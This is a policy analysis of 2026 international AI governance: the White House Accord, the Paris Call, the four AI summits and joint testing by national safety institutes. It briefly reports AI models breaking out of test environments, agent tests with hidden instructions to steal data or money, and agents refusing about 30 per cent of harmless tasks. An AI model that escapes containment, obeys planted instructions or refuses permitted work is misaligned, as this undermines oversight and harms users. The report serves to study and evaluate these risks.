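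The Paris Call could gain dates in the same way. But the White House had to persuade only six companies, all of which depend on its goodwill, while no common authority governs the Call's 20 signatories. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the Call's content, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

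A company could also give these promises legal force, perhaps unintentionally, because California's SB 53 holds large developers to their own safety frameworks. If OpenAI copied the four layers of the White House's Accord into its framework, California could fine it for breaking them.

### Could one audit satisfy both promises?

Anthropic and OpenAI have to keep both promises, so it matters whether the same work will do for each.

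| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | An auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's safeguards work | Qualified independent experts evaluate models |
| Who receives the results | An independent committee of the company's board | The public, if the results are not sensitive |
| Main dangers | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or gain access unintentionally | Cybersecurity, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control |
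| Reporting incidents | Not among the four layers | Early warnings and notice of serious incidents, including possible losses of control |
| Stopping a model | Not among the four layers | Developers set up ways to interrupt it |
| What governments must do | Nothing | Open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders |

The Accord and the Paris Call list nearly the same dangers, and a single evaluator could probably do most of the testing for both. They differ mainly in what happens after the testing. Suppose an evaluator finds in January that an OpenAI model can get out of its test environment. Under the Accord, the evaluator tells the board committee, which has to make sure that the company fixes the problem. Under the Paris Call, OpenAI should also publish the result in a standard format, unless it is sensitive. A working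 method of escape is the kind of result a company would call sensitive, so the public might learn only that the model had been tested. If the same thing happened at Google, only its board would have to be told.

The Paris Call does go further on incidents by including possible losses of control. This would probably cover a breakout in which nobody is hurt, such as the imaginary San Francisco company's, which California's definition does not cover. But it is not clear whom the company should warn, or how quickly. The signatories agreed only to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

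The two texts also differ on responsibility. The Accord makes each company responsible for its own technology, while the Paris signatories wrote that no state, company or international organisation could "solely manage all these risks". Anthropic and OpenAI can accept both without contradiction, since a company may be responsible for its models and still need help. The ideas still lead to different policies, because an audit report can sensibly stop at an internal board if each company can manage its own risks, but has to reach people outside the company if none can. Trump also presented the Accord as part of a race, saying at the signing that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. A government that sees the contest this way has little reason to tell a rival what its auditors found.

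### What a missing reference proves

Officials can coordinate without saying so in their texts, so a missing cross-reference proves little by itself. The drafters may also have left it out because they disliked the other text, did not know about it, or thought it was irrelevant.

The omission of the Hiroshima code of conduct at Évian may not mean that the G7 has lost interest in it. The leaders addressed their request on frontier AI to finance ministers, in a statement about economic growth, where a code for developers would be out of place. That statement was one of nine they adopted, according to Macron's closing remarks, which the G7 Research Group published. The omission would be stronger evidence of lost interest if the G7 had published a text on AI safety that left out the code. Companies can also keep following a code that leaders have stopped mentioning.

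Counting references, like counting commitments, can miss substance. The G7 Research Group found that digital matters made up 47 per cent of all commitments in the leaders' declarations of 2025 and a smaller share at Évian. It attributed the drop largely to the high total number of commitments and the space given to wars and economic problems, and judged that Évian more than made up for it in substance.

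According to ABC Color, the French presidency presented the Paris Call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. Companies had already made safety promises at the Seoul summit in 2024, in a text separate from the governments'. The claim is therefore true only if "first" means that presidents and chief executives signed the same document. Describing the Call as a first makes it harder to ask whether the companies kept their earlier promises before they made new ones.

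Similar wording without cross-references is just as ambiguous. The September statement, the White House Accord and the Paris Call appeared within seven weeks of one another, and all three deal with models that get into systems they should not. The drafters may have consulted each other, but they had also all just read about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models breaking out of tests, and could have written similar text independently in response. The shared commitment to outside evaluation is better evidence of contact, because Anthropic and OpenAI were involved in both the Accord and the Call, and companies prefer not to make incompatible promises. Drafts or negotiators' accounts would settle the question.

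The most significant missing connection may be with the European Union. No EU representative was listed as a participant in Paris, and dpa-AFX asked in a heading whether the initiative was an attempt to bypass the EU. Three of the six signatory states, Finland, France and the Netherlands, are EU members. If the Paris signatories design a warning system separate from the EU's, a company could have to report the same breakout twice, in two formats.

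### Whether many forums can work together

Some researchers think that having several forums is an advantage. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* describes distributed governance that develops step by step, with many centres working in parallel and benefiting from their connections. On this view, foundational AI is unlike earlier technologies, so no single institution is likely to get the rules right the first time. Finance ministers can study the effect on banks while testing institutes study hacking. If one forum stalls, as the UN may if the United States keeps rejecting global control of AI, the others can continue.

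The 2026 initiatives fit this picture in some respects. The G7 gave economic questions to economic officials, the Accord dealt with the internal organisation of companies, and the Paris Call took up the sharing of test results. None of them needed the others' permission. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, sees Évian as an example of institutions adapting to a more divided world. It accepts that flexible groups may respond faster, but says they raise serious questions about legitimacy and representation. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the G7 statement at Évian as partners. No African government has signed the Paris Call, although Sierra Leone took part in the Paris meeting.

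The argument for having several forums is stronger when they divide the work than when they compete over the same task. Ten groups can usefully test ten different dangers, but ten different incident reporting forms are worse than one. When the goal is restraint, having several forums lets a reluctant government sign the least demanding text and still claim to take part.

There will be several chances to connect these efforts in 2027, starting with the Geneva summit in June. According to Libnanews, Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to put AI high on the agenda during the United Kingdom's G20 presidency and has offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute. Guterres's deadline falls in November. Before the Geneva summit, the six companies in the Accord are due to have minimum standards, and the Paris signatories have to choose a format for their repository. Anthropic and OpenAI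 will have to work with both, and they have the most to gain from making the standards and the format match.

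## What the four summits produced and what followed

Most of the initiatives of 2026 are too new to judge by their results, but the summits have had more time to have an effect. Well over a year has passed since Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, and more than nine months since New Delhi.

Dates help separate what a summit caused from what happened around the same time. If a government set up an institute before a summit began, the discussions there cannot have led to it. But the government might still have acted because it was about to host the summit and wanted something to announce.

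### Bletchley Park, November 2023

About 150 people attended the first summit. In the declaration published by the UK Government, the signatories said they would build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and that each would develop its own national policies to address them, which might differ between countries.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further and agreed a plan with ten companies for testing AI models, according to the UK Government. The governments planned to build up their own ability to test models and, where they safely could, to share the results with other countries where a model would be used. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

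The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also records bolder suggestions from participants, including that companies should sometimes have to prove a model safe before releasing it and that governments should test models early in training. Several participants thought voluntary promises would eventually need legal force. The participants agreed to return to these ideas at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

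The best-known result associated with Bletchley is the British AI Safety Institute, and most of its history comes before the summit:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| About July | Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce starts building a team to test models |
| 25 October | The government publishes a discussion paper on frontier risks |
| 26 October | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces the institute |
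| 27 October | Seven companies publish their safety policies |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI, and the G7 publishes its code of conduct |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets, and Britain launches the institute on the second day |

Britain would almost certainly have had a body that tested frontier models even without the Bletchley summit. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that his government had already invested £100 million in the taskforce and that companies had given Britain privileged access to their models. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute as a permanent version of the taskforce, with the same chair, Ian Hogarth. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace both the institute and the summit to the concern that followed the release of ChatGPT in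 late 2022. The summit may have made the institute permanent sooner, and it gave Britain a chance to find partners. The United States and Singapore had both agreed to work with the institute by the time it launched.

Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and four other companies published safety policies on the same day, five days before an international summit on AI safety. They are unlikely to have picked the same day by chance. Some of them would have published a policy eventually, but the date suggests that the summit led them to do it then.

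A year after Bletchley, Britain and the United States had safety institutes, and governments had agreed to connect them. Britain had not passed legislation. The government elected in 2024 promised a law, but in July 2025 a minister was still describing it as an "ambition" in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025).

### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' clearest lasting product is a scientific report. In the speech announcing the institute, Sunak also proposed an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Every country at Bletchley welcomed the idea. The British science ministry commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the group writing the report.

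An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit, and the second on 3 February 2026, thirteen days before the one in New Delhi.

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. Governments have more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose main summaries they approve line by line. The AI report also makes no specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, 2026), so a government can back it without committing itself to any policy.

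The United States declined to sign the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, although it had backed the first edition a year earlier. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) cites a TIME interview in which Bengio said that American officials had commented on drafts before refusing to sign the final version. Bengio called the refusal "largely symbolic" because the report does not depend on American support, but he also said that a wider consensus would be better. TIME found it unclear whether Washington objected to the content or was retreating from international cooperation in general. Equitable Futures favours the second explanation and points to the American withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

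There is little evidence that the report has changed policy. The leaders in Seoul said they would use such assessments to guide and align their policies "where appropriate". The Paris and New Delhi declarations do not mention the report, though a new edition had come out in the two weeks before each one. Bengio told TIME that opinion and theory drove the debate in late 2023, and that "we're starting to have a much more mature discussion". But he is judging the effect of his own work, and models also improved greatly over those years, which would have given people more evidence to discuss.

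A scientific report like Bengio's would probably have appeared without Bletchley, but later. *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General* introduced the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel shortly before the Geneva dialogue of July 2026, about two years after Bengio's interim version. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the panel began with a co-chair who had already led a similar report.

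### Seoul, May 2024

Ministers in Seoul made the most precise safety promise in any of the governments' texts. In the statement that the Australian Government reproduces, they said they planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

They also looked forward to the final version of Bengio's report by the same date. The plan for an International Network of safety institutes and the companies' promise to publish safety frameworks also came from the Seoul summit.

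Nine months later Bengio's team had published the report and the network existed, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds and did not mention any proposals for them. One likely reason is that no person or body had the job of drafting the thresholds, whereas the report had a chair and writers, and the network had institutes with staff and budgets. Companies wrote their own thresholds into their safety frameworks, and lawmakers in Brussels and California used computing power as a rough substitute.

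The network might have formed without the Seoul summit, since Britain had already agreed partnerships with the United States and Singapore in November 2023. But those partnerships were bilateral, and the summit probably deserves credit for bringing ten countries and the EU into one group while several of them were still setting up their institutes.

### Paris, February 2025

The French hosts wanted a much larger meeting. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, and President Macron used it to attract investment. France announced commitments worth more than €109 billion, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

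The statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published, has six priorities, including access to AI in poorer countries and AI's effect on jobs. The signatories announced a platform to support AI projects in the public interest and welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use. They also wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on employment.

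The French summit's statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories commended the earlier summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation. The ideas that participants at Bletchley had put off until this summit, such as proof of safety before release, do not appear.

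The signatories of the Paris statement reaffirmed their commitment to a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, two of the larger items in the statement. Both now exist, but the summit deserves little credit for either because UN members had already agreed to them five months earlier, in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

Officials negotiated the statement before the heads of government met. EU members finished voting to endorse it on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, and officials circulated the text for adoption the next day "with a minor update in the title", according to the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Diplomats normally work this way, negotiating in the weeks before a summit, and the fixed date gives them a reason to finish. Speeches at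 the summit therefore come too late to change the text.

People concerned about AI safety criticized the summit. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had urged countries not to sign. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits because existing forums could do the work, but India held the next one a year later.

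### Why the United States and the United Kingdom declined

The United States never officially explained its refusal to sign in Paris, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reported that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral governance and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance's speech fits that account. He told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about opportunity (Shivaram, 2025, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*, NPR).

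Britain objected that the text did too little. Twycross wrote that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. She added that Britain agreed with much of it and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

The two objections were compatible, although commentators treated them as opposites. A statement with more on national security and less on diversity and the environment could in principle have satisfied both governments, but it might have lost other signatories.

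Britain's explanation for refusing to sign the Paris statement is open to doubt. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, said it was hard to see what in the statement the government disagreed with. A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention national security and is no clearer about global governance. Either the government had lowered its standards or its stated reasons were incomplete. A wish to stay close to Washington would explain both decisions, because the United States also refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi. The only evidence for that motive is that the two countries made the same choice on these two occasions, which is a very small sample.

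Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute within days of the Paris summit. A month later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. The summit caused neither change, because both governments had settled on their new priorities beforehand.

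### New Delhi, February 2026

The Indian summit was larger still. *The Big Picture*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, reports more than 20 heads of state, 60 ministers and over 500,000 visitors in five days, though most of the visitors were members of the general public.

The declaration is organised around seven themes, or "chakras", including skills, access to AI resources, science and energy efficiency. Nearly all its operative sentences concern projects that governments may choose to join. The signatories "take note of" a charter for spreading AI resources, a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy, and a network of scientific institutions. In diplomacy, taking note of something means acknowledging it without necessarily approving it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration,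 New Delhi* (2026).

In the passage closest to safety, on "secure and trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of security and of industry-led voluntary measures. They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. The library could help a government that has no testing institute, but nobody has to use or contribute to it.

Here too, officials had finished the text before the summit. A draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the final version only in spelling, punctuation and similar small corrections. Published totals of signatories differ partly because governments kept joining after the event. Three more signed between 21 and 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

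Under the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings. Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

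Neither promise concerns dangerous capabilities. Testing in more languages has some bearing on safety, because a model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in Hindi or Swahili. But a company that wants Indian customers already has a commercial reason to make its models work in Indian languages, so that promise is likely to have little effect. Releasing usage data is less obviously in a company's interest, and it would help economists who study jobs if companies released the data in comparable forms.

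India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit. Fortune described the week as strong on investment and weak on binding commitments. The supply-chain agreement is probably the New Delhi result with the most practical consequences for India, and it needed a meeting between two governments rather than ninety.

### How safety left the agenda

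The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces an arc from existential risk at Bletchley to AI's real-world impact in New Delhi. A simple word count shows that the change was not gradual:

| Text | Uses of "risk" or "risks" | What the signatories said about frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 18 | They could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 4 | Their developers have a particular responsibility |
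| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 22 | They could help make weapons or evade human control |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 1 | Nothing |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 0 | Nothing |

These counts are crude, and the texts differ in length, but the Seoul ministerial statement mentioned risk more often than any earlier summit text. The statement from the next summit, nine months later, barely mentioned it.

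France changed its summit's theme from safety to action before Donald Trump won the US presidency, so the change of government in Washington does not fully explain the shift. The British chair's summary of November 2023 still referred to "forthcoming AI Safety Summits" in South Korea and France. By 21 May 2024, almost six months before Trump's election, the leaders in Seoul were calling the French meeting the "AI Action Summit". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, accuses the Paris summit of "boosterism" and of abandoning its predecessors' caution.

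National politics also mattered. Lawfare found the same shift in the G7's statements, which moved from enthusiasm about AI to worry about safety and then back to prosperity. The G7 has different hosts and its own officials, so a cause common to both forums, such as competition for investment, is more plausible than a French decision alone.

There is also a reasonable case for the broader agenda. Participants at Bletchley had already asked governments to tackle present harms, such as bias and fraud, with the same urgency as frontier risks. Most of the countries in New Delhi have no frontier developer to regulate, so a declaration that dealt only with testing frontier models would have given Fiji or Paraguay almost nothing to do. But the broader agenda displaced from the text the subject for which Britain had started the series.

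### Smaller meetings, a stronger series or simply more meetings

Chatham House published *Do AI summits work?* (2026) during the New Delhi summit. The London think tank expected no meaningful agreement on governance because the summit was "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas". The declaration three days later bore this out. The paper proposes developing solutions in small expert or regional meetings, then taking them to large gatherings to win wider support. Its examples include efforts to agree on technical standards, a campaign for "red lines" that no AI system should cross, and a conference of safety researchers that attracts Chinese scientists.

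Chatham House also cites the International AI Safety Report, which it thinks can build trust between rival countries because scientists lead it. This is its best evidence, since the report has continued through two changes of summit theme and the loss of American backing. But governments launched the report at a summit, Bletchley, which had about 150 participants, so the example may support smaller summits more than it supports replacing them.

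A second difficulty with small meetings is that an expert workshop can produce a good standard but cannot bring Washington or Beijing to adopt it. Chatham House concedes that many efforts at international governance are a "non-starter" without those two governments. The small leaders' meeting in Seoul produced a fairly specific text, but China did not sign it.

A second camp wants to rebuild the series. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues published their proposals in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), a month before the Paris summit. The 30 authors include Bengio, the Oxford researcher Robert Trager, and academics from Chinese institutions.

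| | How the series has worked | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | The host decides whom to invite | Track 1, for leading AI countries and companies, deals with advanced AI. Track 2, for a wider group, deals with AI in the public interest |
| Agenda | The host sets it | Track 1 countries set their own agenda under a plan covering several years. The host sets Track 2's |
| Staff | Each host assembles a team | A small core team stays on from summit to summit and works with the host's staff |
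| Succession | Informal | Track 1 countries choose hosts two years ahead, and the past, present and next hosts plan together |
| Between summits | No fixed programme | Technical and ministerial meetings review progress on earlier promises |

Velasco and colleagues argue that the early summits worked because they came regularly and had a subject no other forum covered. Their main example is that companies promised safety frameworks at Seoul with the Paris summit as a deadline, and CSIS found that many complied. They also credit the summits with the British and American safety institutes, but the dates above make this doubtful, at least for the British one. Several of the authors have a stake in the series, and organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo.

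Their warnings have held up better. In January 2025 they feared that the summits' focus would drift and that future hosts might know less about advanced AI safety than Britain and South Korea did. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an update published in July 2026, finds that the series has grown but still relies on agendas set by hosts and an ad hoc secretariat, which limit its long-term effect on policy. The lost promise about thresholds illustrates this problem, since a core team with a list of commitments would at least have asked the French hosts what had become of it.

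The reform's success would depend partly on which countries get into Track 1. Possible criteria include a country's AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, and expert talent. Only Track 1 countries could host, so applying the criteria strictly might have excluded some of the governments most eager to do so. Many developing countries came to New Delhi because they wanted a say in how AI develops, and they would notice if they were left out of decisions about its most powerful forms. Applying the criteria more loosely would admit more countries and bring back the crowding.

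The proposal would also leave hosts with final authority over what their summits deliver, so a host that wanted to talk about investment could still keep safety out of the main declaration, regardless of the Track 1 discussions. A secretariat cannot make a US administration sign something it dislikes, although it can remind the United States of a promise.

Some of the arrangements are emerging without a formal decision. The United Arab Emirates has a part in the Geneva summit before it hosts its own, which resembles the memo's plan for overlapping hosts. The Swiss government has also consulted widely, receiving a report based on a round table on 1 April 2026 and an open call for written contributions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026). At the Global Network Initiative's workshop in May, Swiss officials said the summit's format and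 scope were still open.

Others think the meetings are worth having even if they never lead to an agreement. Chatham House reports the argument that an imperfect summit is better than none. The Future of Life Institute was disappointed with the Paris summit but still calls the summits key opportunities, citing the scientific report as an example.

A smaller case comes from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners. Its *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026) says that its staff noticed in Paris that nobody had defined the core functions of AI assurance, the work of checking that AI systems do what their makers claim. They worked on the problem with others for a year, published a report in New Delhi, and now hold regular calls to prepare for Geneva. Paris also had around 100 side events over about ten days, where researchers kept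 discussing loss of control while the leaders talked about growth.

Summits clearly help people who already want to cooperate, but the evidence that they influence anyone else is weaker. The Partnership produced only a report, and its staff might have found the gap without going to Paris. Summits also take up officials' time, and Tanner and colleagues describe a calendar that was already crowded in 2026. Summits can increase rivalry too. In Paris, Macron promoted French investment, and Vance warned Europe against regulation and left before the President of the European Commission spoke.

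Regular attendance would be more useful if each summit began with a report on whether governments had kept their promises from the last one. Governments could then learn something about one another's reliability even in years when they signed nothing new. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration contains such a report, and the ministers who promised proposals on thresholds have never had to explain in a summit text why there were none.

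## Joint testing by national AI safety institutes

The ministers who met in Seoul never received their proposals on thresholds, but the network of testing institutes that leaders proposed at the same summit held its first meeting within six months. Engineers, linguists and statisticians do most of the network's work. Its record shows how well governments coordinate when the subject is technical and ministers do not take part.

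### Members and outsiders

The International Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Germany and Italy had endorsed the plan for the network in Seoul but take part only through the EU.

American officials now leave the summit out of their account of the network's founding. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the American institute alone, under a name the institute took seven months after the founding. Other members do trace their cooperation to the summits. For example, the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* presents their partnership as building on the Bletchley Declaration. The two governments agreed to exchange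 staff and share computing power before Canada had opened its institute. Britain has a similar agreement with Australia, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*.

China and India have institutes too, but neither belongs to the network. Chinese membership looks unlikely as long as NIST describes American participation as a way to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched its own initiative, which Tanner and colleagues describe as a call for organisations worldwide to pool their testing capabilities.

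Network members test Chinese models anyway, because anyone can download those with published weights. UK AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The American centre has also assessed GLM-5.2.

### Names, mandates and money

The British institute removed "safety" from its name in February 2025, the American one in June and the network in December. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026. Australia announced its own AI Safety Institute two weeks before the network changed its name.

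The renamed institutes' stated purpose changed more than their testing. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expected in June 2025 that the American institute's core mission would continue (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*), and the centre still tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. But according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job also includes protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international standards.

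The members can still agree on test methods, which is a coordination problem. But one member participates partly to keep foreign rules off its companies, while another, the EU, enforces such rules.

The network made Britain its coordinator when it changed its name (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Britain is the obvious choice, since its institute has far more money than any other. The figures below come from different years, and the conversions into pounds are rough.

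| Institute | Budget | Per year, in pounds | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year | £66 million | About 100 |
| United States | About $10 million in 2026 | £7.5 million | – |
| South Korea | 10 to 20 billion won a year (planned) | £5–10 million | At least 30 (planned) |
| Singapore | S$10 million a year | £6 million | – |
| Canada | CA$50 million over five years | £5 million | – |
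| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | £4 million | – |
| Japan | – | – | About 23 |

Britain spends about sixteen times as much on its institute as Australia, and at least twice as much as the other five institutes with known budgets combined. The network would lose most of its capacity if a British government lost interest. Still, the smaller institutes have done more than one would expect from their budgets. Singapore, with less than a tenth of Britain's budget, ran most of the language tests described below, and Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud. The British staff figure and the American budget come from The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

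### Three exercises

The network published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

| | November 2024, San Francisco | February 2025, Paris | July 2025, Vancouver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four models under test and two as judges, all unnamed |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Requests involving crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks; hacking | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information by AI agents; hacking |
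| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 |
| Who ran the tests | The US, the UK and Singapore | Singapore and the UK, with reruns by Australia and Japan | Singapore, the UK, the EU and Australia, with variations by France and South Korea |

The institutes intended all three exercises to improve test methods, and they repeatedly warned readers not to treat the scores as judgments of the models. The first exercise is the most informative about method, because three institutes gave the same model the same questions and got different results.

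### How one model got three scores

One of the tests was GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Take an invented problem of the same kind: a school buys 25 desks at $48 each and 25 chairs at $22 each, so how much does it spend? An institute would test the model on it like this:

1. Staff put eight solved problems in front of the new one. The solutions show each step of the working, which encourages the model to reason in the same way.
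2. They choose the settings, including how much randomness the model may use and how long its answer can be. They count length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. The model writes: "The desks cost 25 × $48 = $1,200. The chairs cost 25 × $22 = $550. Together they cost $1,750."
4. A small program called a parser picks the final number out of this text.
5. Another program compares that number with the answer key, which contains 1750, and marks it right only if the two match exactly.

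Suppose three institutes test a model that can do the sum. The first institute's parser deletes dollar signs and commas, then takes the last number, so it finds 1750 and marks the answer right. The second's treats a comma as a break between numbers, so it finds 750 and marks the answer wrong. The third has a good parser but a tight token limit, which cuts the model off after the chairs. The last number is then 550, which is also marked wrong.

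Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a test in which three institutes got different scores for the same model. The American institute measured 96.4 per cent correct, the British 94.8 and the Singaporean 89.9, although the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same eight solved problems. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to parsing and token limits. Singapore's score rose to 96.2, so roughly six in ten of the errors it had first counted came from the test rather than the model.

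This is coordination in the strict sense, because one government changed its result after talking to two others. The British score has a margin of 0.6 points and the American one a margin of 0.5, so the ranges don't overlap even after the debugging. This gap matters because the same model would have exceeded a legal limit of 95 per cent by the American score but not by the British one.

The second test produced a wider gap, and here nobody had made a mistake. SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about a passage of text, some of which the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model invents something. The institutes scored it with F1, which combines how many of the model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds:

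| Institute | Instructions to the model | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic, with no solved examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four solved examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The Americans had spent extra time improving their instructions. The right score depends on what a government wants to know. Ordinary users type short, careless questions, so basic instructions better show how often they will get an invented answer. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will keep trying until something works. A test for dangerous abilities should therefore involve as much effort as the attacker would make, or a low score could make a dangerous model look safe.

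### Languages, agents and AI judges

The network applied these lessons in its second exercise. For the hacking tests, members agreed on the settings in advance and all used the same British program, Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time afterwards because nobody had to work out whose code differed.

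The language tests revealed a different problem, which was disagreement between AI and human judges. Members translated over 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran them on the two models, and a third model judged whether each response was acceptable. Native speakers at the institutes then judged the same responses. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese responses and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. Often the tested model had begun with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The AI judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, while the human annotator rejected it because the details seemed to encourage the test.

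Some disagreements came from national law. The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, found that prompts meant to test respect for copyright included T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Two governments could therefore agree on all the test settings and still disagree about whether a model's response was acceptable.

The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were harmless but contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. Members had asked after the second exercise that the AI judges' verdicts not influence the human annotators, so the organisers kept the verdicts off the main annotation sheet but available for reference. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*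 that one agent passed about 46 per cent of its tasks on average across languages and the other about 23 per cent.

These numbers look alarming partly because they count incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The institutes gave each agent only 156 tasks in each language and ran each test once.

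The AI judges did worse on agent tasks than in conversation. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that they disagreed with humans on about 23 and 28 per cent of cases and were usually more lenient. One judge did not flag a request to move money out of stolen accounts. A government that wants to test agents on thousands of tasks therefore still has to pay people to read the results, which is harder for an institute with Australia's budget than for one with Britain's.

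In the hacking strand, Britain, the EU and Australia changed one setting at a time on two models. Most changes made little difference, and the choice of benchmark mattered most. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, hurt the performance of only one model. The full report identifies it as Model E, while the British summary says it was Model F. This error is minor, but a regulator who relied on the summary would have adjusted the wrong test.

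The United States is the only one of the ten members not listed as a participant in the third exercise, although the hacking strand used test code that the American centre had written. The Americans had helped analyse the results of the second exercise, which were published in Paris while their government was refusing to sign the summit's statement. Their technical staff could evidently keep working with colleagues during a diplomatic dispute, at least for a while.

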